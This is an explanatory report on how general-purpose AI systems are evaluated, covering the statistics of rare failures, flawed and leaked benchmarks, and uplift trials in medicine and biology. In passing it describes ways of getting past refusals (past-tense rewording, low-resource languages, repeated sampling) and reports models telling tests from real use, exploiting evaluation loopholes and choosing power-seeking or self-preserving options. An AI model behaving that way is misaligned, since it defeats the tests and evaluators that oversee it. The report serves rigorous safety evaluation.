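# Spot checks and red-teaming of general-purpose AI: what they miss and what evaluators need

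## How general-purpose AI systems are evaluated

A general-purpose AI system is a computer system that can do many kinds of task, most of which its developer never specified in advance. For example, people use OpenAI's ChatGPT to draft letters, fix computer programs and ask about a rash. At the core of such a system is a model, a very large mathematical function whose internal settings a developer has adjusted using huge quantities of text, images or other data. The system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as a chat window or a filter on outputs. Evaluation means finding out what a model or system can do, how it tends to behave and where it fails. Companies and governments base their decisions about releasing new models partly on the results.

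The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an official survey of this work. Governments agreed to support it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired each edition so far: an interim version, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*; the first full version, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*; and its successor, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The report summarises published research and recommends no policies. All three editions warn that existing tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave once people use it.

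### A system with no fixed list of uses

A car brake has one job, so an engineer can define failure and name the conditions that matter (speed, load, a wet road, worn pads). The engineer can test at points across that range and reasonably assume that the brake will perform between two tested points roughly as it did at them. Physics helps predict how it will behave in conditions that weren't tested. The engineer ends up with a number that a regulator can require the manufacturer to meet.

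The first difficulty in evaluating general-purpose AI is listing the conditions to test. Bengio noted in January 2025 that the same system may give medical advice, search code for vulnerabilities and generate photos. Bengio judges it likely impossible to list every real situation in advance. Evaluators have tried to be broad, and one test suite, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, combines 16 scenarios with seven measures, including robustness and fairness. But 16 scenarios are very few compared with the number of uses that the 700 million or more weekly users of leading systems will think of.

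Evaluators also cannot assume that a model will behave similarly on inputs that fall between the ones they tested. Small changes to a user's prompt can change a model's answers considerably, and Bengio and colleagues cite work in which just putting a harmful request into the past tense bypassed a model's trained refusals. Evaluators cannot rely on knowledge of the design either, as a brake engineer can rely on physics, because developers train a model instead of writing its rules and often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. For some harms, people disagree about what counts as a failure, such as which sentences are toxic or biased. Makers of other safety-critical products often have to meet a numerical threshold for reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet offer a comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a given harmful behaviour.

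Exams work for licensing doctors and lawyers, who also face situations no examiner listed, because people who pass tend to have many abilities the exam doesn't test. A model can pass an exam without having those other abilities. Bengio gives the example of the bar exam, where a pass does not show that a model can write an effective legal brief.

### The kinds of evaluation

Most evaluation in machine learning uses a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, so that anyone can test any model on it and compare the results. SimpleQA Verified, for example, uses short factual questions to measure how reliably a model recalls facts. Evaluators use benchmarks to study two different things, what a model can do and what it tends to do.

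A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do when the evaluator makes it try. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe a software-security competition in which an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A *propensity evaluation* tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. An evaluator might ask the same factual question twice, with the user stating a different opinion each time, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have found that several widely used chatbots sometimes match their stated views to the user's, whether or not those views are true.

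Evaluators need nearly opposite methods to test a model's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). To find the limit of a capability, they have to push the model hard, since a weak attempt reveals little about what a determined user could get. They have to avoid such pressure when testing a propensity because it changes the behavior being tested. A good result on one kind of test does not substitute for a good result on the other. For example, a model may be able to write malicious code but almost always refuse, which is reassuring only if it keeps refusing.

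*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs or situations that make a system behave harmfully. If a system refuses a request in English, a red-teamer might try the same request in Swahili, a language with far less text in the training data. This worked on some past systems. The advantage of red-teaming over a fixed list of test items is that each attempt can build on the last.

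An *uplift study* is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. For example, two groups of beginners might work on the same laboratory problem, one with only the internet and the other with the internet and a model. The difference between their results is the uplift.

In January 2025, Bengio sorted testing into four layers: tests of the model itself, red-teaming, field tests under real conditions, and long-term monitoring of effects on people and society. Work in AI safety has focused heavily on testing models, often after developers have finished building them. Safety engineers in other fields consider it critical to analyze hazards before a design is complete, but AI developers often skip this stage.

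### From a named risk to a release decision

The question of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon illustrates how these methods feed into a release decision. Bengio and colleagues survey the evidence on this question. There are six steps between asking it and releasing a model, and at most of them the evaluator replaces something hard to observe with something easier.

The evaluator starts by defining the risk specifically enough to test. "AI and bioweapons" is too vague. A testable question specifies the person, the task and the comparison, such as whether someone with no laboratory training could get further towards producing a known pathogen with this model than with the internet alone. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps beginners or mainly makes people with existing expertise more efficient, and an evaluator who asks only about beginners will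 learn little about the second group.

Researchers testing whether a model could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen cannot responsibly ask volunteers to make one, and the law would often forbid it. They therefore rely on "benign proxy tasks", harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, such as culturing low-risk bacteria or synthesising pharmaceuticals. They also test knowledge, for example by asking a model why a virology experiment has gone wrong. Governments often classify the data that would show how well these substitutes reflect the actual risk.

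The evaluator then chooses which version of the model to run. A public chatbot will often refuse questions about pathogens, so a low score may show only that it refused to answer. In one recent uplift study, the researchers used systems without the relevant safeguards, which is better for measuring capability but doesn't predict what an ordinary customer would get. Tools, prompts and the number of attempts also affect the score.

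The results are mixed. On a test of knowledge, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. On uplift, the study that tested systems without safeguards found that they gave people substantial help with the proxy tasks, compared with the internet alone. Earlier uplift studies had found no effect, or a small one that was generally not statistically significant. These findings probably conflict less than they appear to, because the earlier studies tested weaker models and had few participants, who may have been unrepresentative. Their results are compatible with a real effect today, and perhaps with one at the time.

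Evaluators have to infer real-world risk from test scores. The scores may overstate the danger, because a novice with expert advice still needs materials, equipment and some laboratory skill, though it remains hard to say how much these barriers hold people back. The scores may also understate it, because evaluators usually assess one tool at a time, whereas a determined person could combine a chatbot with specialised software for biological design. The size of the error is unknown, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether these evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

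The developer must still decide whether to release the model. During 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The companies did not need proof that the models were dangerous. A developer with a different default could have read the same scores as no proof of harm and released the model without extra safeguards. The decision to add safeguards therefore depended largely on a rule about the burden of proof, and less on the measurements than one might have expected.

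Developers largely set such rules themselves. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. As of February 2026, there was no established way to check, before a model's release, whether its developer was right to judge a risk acceptable.

### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the evaluation of general-purpose AI systems, and they do it first. Bengio observed in 2024 that the organisations building the most advanced systems also do most of the red-teaming of them. They have an advantage because they know what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this information to themselves. They also stand to lose from any delay that a bad result would cause.

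Government institutes are the main public-sector evaluators. The British and American AI Safety Institutes (the British one is now called the AI Security Institute) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before its release and published a technical report on the evaluation. By 2026 the American government was also influencing when companies released models to the public. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time for capability assessments, and launched it publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyberattack capabilities.

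The other evaluators are universities, non-profit groups and commercial firms. Some build tests for anyone to use. For example, MLCommons, an engineering consortium, produced a safety benchmark that covers seven categories of risk, such as misinformation. Others examine particular models, with or without the developer's cooperation, and what they can examine depends heavily on how much access the developer gives them. Bengio judged in January 2025 that companies' own assessments were essential but insufficient for proper oversight, and that outside evaluators lacked the resources, expertise and access to fill the gap.

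### The warning in three editions

The three International AI Safety Reports share a chair and several writers, so their agreement about testing should not count as three independent findings. The changes between them are more informative. Companies with an interest in the conclusions, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed both full editions, though they did not necessarily endorse every line.

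In May 2024, Bengio described testing models on various inputs as "spot checks". He wrote that these help reveal strengths and weaknesses but "do not provide quantitative safety guarantees" and "often miss hazards and overestimate or underestimate capabilities". This is because a system may behave differently in other circumstances, with other users, or after someone adjusts its components. His objection is that evaluators test some situations and draw a conclusion about all of them.

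The January 2025 edition keeps the phrase "spot checks" and defines it as "testing the behaviour of a general-purpose AI in a set of specific situations". Bengio adds that "evaluators need substantial expertise, resources, and sufficient access to relevant information". For a comprehensive assessment, they often also need more time, more direct access to models and training data, and more information about technical methods than companies typically provide. A developer could quickly grant evaluators more time and access if it chose to. A skilled evaluator who can see inside the model would surely choose better situations to test, but even full access would not make it possible to test every situation.

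By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were using the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's performance in tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Such tests can still be informative, even if they fall well short of being reliable. In one of their examples, researchers gave language models further training to make them sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, but they scored about the same on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

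Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Evaluators can add tests when a spot check covers too few situations, but adding more of the same recognisable kind will not help if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test.

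## What a clean test result says about rare failures

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 prompts and it answers every one safely. Bengio wrote that spot checks provide no quantitative safety guarantees, and that is right for the system's behaviour in general. But if the prompts are a random sample of what people will ask and each one is an independent trial, elementary statistics does provide one guarantee, though it is much weaker than "no failures in 1,000" suggests.

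### The bound after zero failures

Let p be the model's true failure rate, meaning the share of all such prompts on which it would misbehave. The model passes one prompt with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would take surprising luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

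upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use it for drug trials in which no patient had a bad reaction.

If 1,000 prompts produce no failures, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result is 0.3%. The true rate may well be zero, but at 0.3%, a system that handles ten million queries a day would fail 30,000 times a day.

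A failure that occurs once in a million queries has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000, or about 0.1%, of appearing in a test of 1,000 prompts. At ten million queries a day, it would still occur about ten times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million clean prompts, and a person or an automated grader would have to check every answer.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would show no failures in tests of different sizes. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

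| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Safety benchmarks are useful for detecting failures as common as those in the top row. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a hundred will almost certainly fail at least once in 520, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure that common. For failures as rare as those in the bottom row, existing tests would come out clean almost regardless of whether the problem exists. Which row matters depends on the harm. A developer can probably accept one rude answer in 100,000, but perhaps not one usable set of instructions for making a pathogen.

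### When the prompts resemble one another

Evaluators seldom write 1,000 unrelated prompts. They might write 20 scenarios and have a program produce 50 variants of each, with different names, places or wording. If a model handles the first 49 variants of a scenario safely, it will probably handle the fiftieth safely too, so the fiftieth adds little information. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Their correction is the effective sample size:

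effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of variants per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. The correlation is 0 if one variant's result gives no information about another's, and 1 if all variants of a scenario always pass or fail together.

With 20 scenarios, 50 variants of each and an assumed correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same scenario, the 1,000 prompts count as about 39 independent ones (1,000/25.5). The rule of three then gives an upper bound of roughly 8% on the failure rate, instead of 0.3%.

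The 8% bound is rough because the correction describes the spread of an average, and Kaur warns that using it in a formula for clean runs is only a first approximation. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets each scenario have its own failure rate and gives a bound of about 3% for the same example. Both bounds are at least ten times higher than the number of prompts alone would suggest.

The effective number of prompts depends heavily on the assumed correlation, and measured values vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.74 among variants of the same school maths problem, but only about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software project. With those values, the 1,000 prompts would count as about 27 or about 340 independent prompts. Both correlations come from capability tests, so neither can be assumed to hold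 for refusals of harmful requests.

Qiu also measured how drawing test problems from fewer templates affects a score. When 100 maths problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% confidence intervals stayed about the same width, so they contained the true score only about half the time.

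A clean result contains no failures from which to estimate how they cluster, so the evaluator has to get the correlation from other data. Qiu found that results from ten earlier systems predicted the spread for a typical new system to within 3%, if the tasks came from at least two software projects. For safety tests, an earlier and less careful version of the same model might provide that data. Writing more scenarios is simpler. At a correlation of 0.5, 500 scenarios with two variants each would count as 667 independent prompts.

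### Attackers choose their prompts

Even with perfectly independent prompts, the bound holds only for the distribution of prompts the evaluator sampled from. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test prompts to the prompts people will use, a clean test result puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Ordinary users may ask different things from those in the test, and attackers do not choose their prompts at random.

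A failure rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, or that one prompt in a million produces a bad answer every time. Ordinary users would run into the same number of failures either way. But in the second case, an attacker who finds such a prompt can use it repeatedly and share it with others.

If every prompt carries a small risk, the attacker can simply keep trying. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

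1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. The same formula gives an evaluator's chance of finding the failure in testing. Real results may differ because a model's outputs are not always independent, as *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out. An attacker who learns from each refusal can also do much better than one who repeats the same request.

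In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around refusals, 10,000 times each to five small, openly available, safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. Over 10,000 samples per request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

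Some of that rise could come from errors by the program that graded the answers. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would produce a false alarm on 63% of requests. Olmo's result suggests that the error rate was lower than that, unless the grader was much more accurate on Olmo's answers. Most of the rise for Llama is therefore probably real, though larger commercial models may behave differently.

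### Estimating and forecasting failures too rare to see

Ten thousand samples per prompt is too many for routine use, so Angell and colleagues also built a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average of the weighted results estimates how often the original would fail. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000.

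Other researchers have estimated the rates of rarer failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, partly undo a model's safety training, measure failures in the altered model, where they are common, and extrapolate back to the original. With about 1,000 graded runs and an inexpensive ungraded scan, they estimated rates as low as around one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and devote more of their samples to answers whose opening words look likely to lead to a failure.

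These methods estimate how a model responds to prompts that the evaluator already has. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast how a model will respond to prompts nobody has tested. They use extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-300-years flood from a few decades of river records.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measure each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may both get a refusal in an ordinary test even if this probability is 1 in 10,000 for the first and 1 in a billion for the second. The researchers take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the number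 of prompts. They then extend the line to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

In an invented example, the worst prompt among 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the worst among 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10^−4). On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The forecast is therefore about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. The developer can get this warning even if every answer in the test was safe.

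In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most extreme, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, against 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake.

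The researchers usually measured the probability of one particular sentence of instructions, because this takes little computation. Angell and colleagues criticise such hand-made stand-ins, and a model can give the same dangerous advice in other words. When Jones and colleagues instead sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword, their forecasts remained accurate, though this was a much smaller experiment on one model. They also got good results for a different failure, in which a model picks a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a multiple-choice question.

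The forecasts depend on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt break that assumption, and ordinary users might too. Angell and colleagues found that even innocently rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three powers of ten, but forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones requires six. They expect the trend to continue but had no practical way to check. An alarming forecast from this method seems a good reason to investigate, but a reassuring one is much weaker grounds for releasing a model.

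### Error bars and repeated runs

An error bar shows how much a score might have differed if the evaluator had drawn different questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) observed that developers rarely reported error bars and explained how to report them. For a test of n pass-or-fail questions with a score of s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

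This formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures. The observed failure rate is zero, so the standard error is also zero, whether the evaluator used ten prompts or 10,000, and an evaluator who relies on the formula will report perfect certainty. The 3/n bound avoids this problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues more generally that the usual error bars are far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommends alternatives that are also easy to use.

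For tests of any size, Miller also recommends error bars that account for any grouping of questions. On one reading test, the adjusted error bar was three times as wide as the ordinary one. Miller advises evaluators to compare two models question by question, because both models tend to do badly on the same questions and much of the noise cancels out. Before starting, evaluators should also check whether the test is large enough to detect the difference they care about, which it often isn't. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%.

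Evaluators also need to run each prompt more than once, because a model's output is partly random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, on one small model, a single run agreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. It recommended at least three runs per prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt.

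That is sensible advice for finding out how a model usually behaves, but it does not help much with rare failures. A majority verdict hides them, because a prompt that produces one dangerous answer in 20 counts as safe. Even 50 clean answers to a prompt are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6% on that prompt. Repeating prompts also does not make up for choosing too narrow a range of them.

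Evaluators who repeat prompts have to report whether they counted failed prompts or failed answers. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2 tests. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a failure rate per prompt, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, so the failure rate per answer matters to them, but nobody can calculate it from what Anthropic published.

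Official guidance has adopted much of the statistical advice. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends running several trials per item, calculating how many items the test needs, and stating the uncertainty of every result. For risk assessment it suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages. It doesn't cover red-teaming or the interpretation of results, so it gives no guidance on what to conclude from a clean result. Developers' own reporting seems to fall well short of these recommendations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

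### When a targeted test is worth more than a random one

This arithmetic assumes that prompts are drawn at random, and red-teamers reasonably reply that random sampling is a poor way to look for rare failures. An expert who knows where models tend to break can often learn more from ten well-chosen prompts than from 10,000 random ones, and Kaur's paper gives a way to work out when.

The evaluator needs to know how likely the search is to find a failure in a dangerous model and how likely it is to find one in an acceptable model. If the chances are 90% and 10%, the search will find nothing 10% of the time with a dangerous model and 90% of the time with an acceptable one, so a clean result is nine times as likely with the acceptable model. An evaluator using random prompts would need about 4,400 of them, all clean, to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather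 than one in 1,000.

Suppose the search succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because the red team is so persistent that it can get something bad out of almost any model. A search that finds nothing is then only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one (15% versus 10%). Kaur invented these percentages for illustration, but they show why a red team's success rate against dangerous models is not enough to interpret a clean result.

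Evaluators can measure the first number by running the search on a model known to have the problem. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them. The second number is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Evaluators must also count searches, not prompts. A red-teamer who tries 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start over without seeing the first person's notes.

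A targeted search is better than random prompts for finding out whether a failure exists, because one reproducible dangerous answer proves that it does, while no number of clean random prompts can rule it out. But a search cannot by itself show how often ordinary users will meet the failure. Jones and colleagues note that an optimised search can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones if it is aimed at the wrong place. To estimate the rate, an evaluator has to sample from realistic use, or know how much more likely the search made each failure and correct for it, as importance sampling does.

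## How test tasks differ from real use

Even a large random sample of prompts can mislead an evaluator if the tasks measure the wrong thing, or measure the right thing under conditions that users never meet. In psychology, a test has *construct validity* if it measures what it claims to measure. A test of mathematical reasoning, for example, should reward reasoning rather than memory. A test has *ecological validity* if its conditions resemble real use closely enough for the result to carry over. A learner who drives well in a simulator with no other traffic, for example, may still be dangerous in a city.

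In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers deal with both problems. They divide a benchmark into four linked steps: a phenomenon, a task, a scoring method and a claim. In GSM8K, a maths benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the score counts exact matches with the right answer. The researchers searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts assess each step.

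Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 41% used at least some artificial tasks, such as invented conversations followed by questions about what the characters believe. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random, which the rule of three requires, and more than a quarter took at least some items because they were easy to get. This can distort a test in ways that are hard to notice. For instance, if a benchmark borrows questions from an exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and the score will not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

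These percentages are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately. The papers date from 2024 or earlier and come from academic conferences, so the review does not show whether developers' private tests of dangerous capabilities are better built.

### Leaked tasks and faulty answer keys

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard measure of how well models write software. Each problem comes from a real bug that programmers have already fixed in a public project. The evaluator gives the model the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, then runs hidden tests to check whether the model's solution is correct.

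OpenAI curated SWE-bench Verified in 2024, with three engineers checking each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the model had not been asked to add.

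That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set, not counting any among the problems that o3 usually solved, which OpenAI did not audit. A perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore have scored only about 84%, and the best models had already scored 80.9%.

Some models had probably seen the answers in training, a problem researchers call *contamination*. The bug reports and fixes are on the public internet, where AI developers collect training data. To test for contamination, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that is missing from the problem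 description but appears in the project's later release notes. These examples show that answers leaked, but not how much the leak raised any model's score.

Overly strict tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but an evaluator cannot assume that these errors cancel out. A model that has memorised the original fix gains most on problems where the tests require a detail that the problem description omits. The ranking of models then partly reflects what was in their training data.

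OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated process with a human check identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers who reviewed the suspicious ones by hand identified 249. Some hidden tests were too strict, as in the earlier benchmark, but others were too lenient and passed incomplete work.

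The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that passed every sound task would need to pass at least 56 of the 200 broken ones to reach 80.3%. Lenient tests may explain many of those passes, and lucky guesses a few. Copying is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

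### When a person has to use the answer

Even a test with fresh questions and an accurate answer key does not show what happens when an ordinary person relies on the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search.

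When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and named relevant conditions more often.

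In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out symptoms the model needed. Partly as a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Participants then often failed to pick it out, since a typical conversation produced about two suggestions and only a third of all suggestions were right. An exam question avoids both problems because its author has already selected the relevant facts and nobody has to decide whether to believe the answer.

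Tests without human participants did not predict how well people would do when using the models. The models did well on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model told to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well in different scenarios from real people.

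The study used models from 2024 and paid its participants £2.25 to imagine symptoms. Someone in pain might describe it more fully and ask more questions. The user's training also seems to matter a great deal. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. The students probably knew which findings to report and could recognise a sensible answer. The ecological validity of a test can therefore differ widely between groups of users.

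### From a quiz to a laboratory

If a model does better in exams than in practice, a medical exam will overstate how much it helps patients, and an exam about making viruses will overstate how dangerous it is. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting quiz. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took.

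Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that kind of knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on tasks that model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

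The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

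In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks, including pipetting and a measurement task. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, expresses "some confidence" that there was no large effect. That seems fair if "large" means a fivefold increase, but neither interval rules out a 2.5-fold increase, which would matter a great deal for a weapon.

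Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. A single exchange could not have revealed these changes. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records and found that the need for hand skills and judgement that text cannot teach only partly explains the trial's results. In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right fragments from a set, which is done on a computer and requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct fragments, and only 12 of them finished the task. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones, often after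 bad advice from a model. Only 29 people began the final assembly with materials and a method that could have worked, so as many as 41% of those with a real chance succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, though better advice from a model doesn't show that people would do better in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which makes success easier than in real life, but they studied beginners who had older models and no specialised tools.

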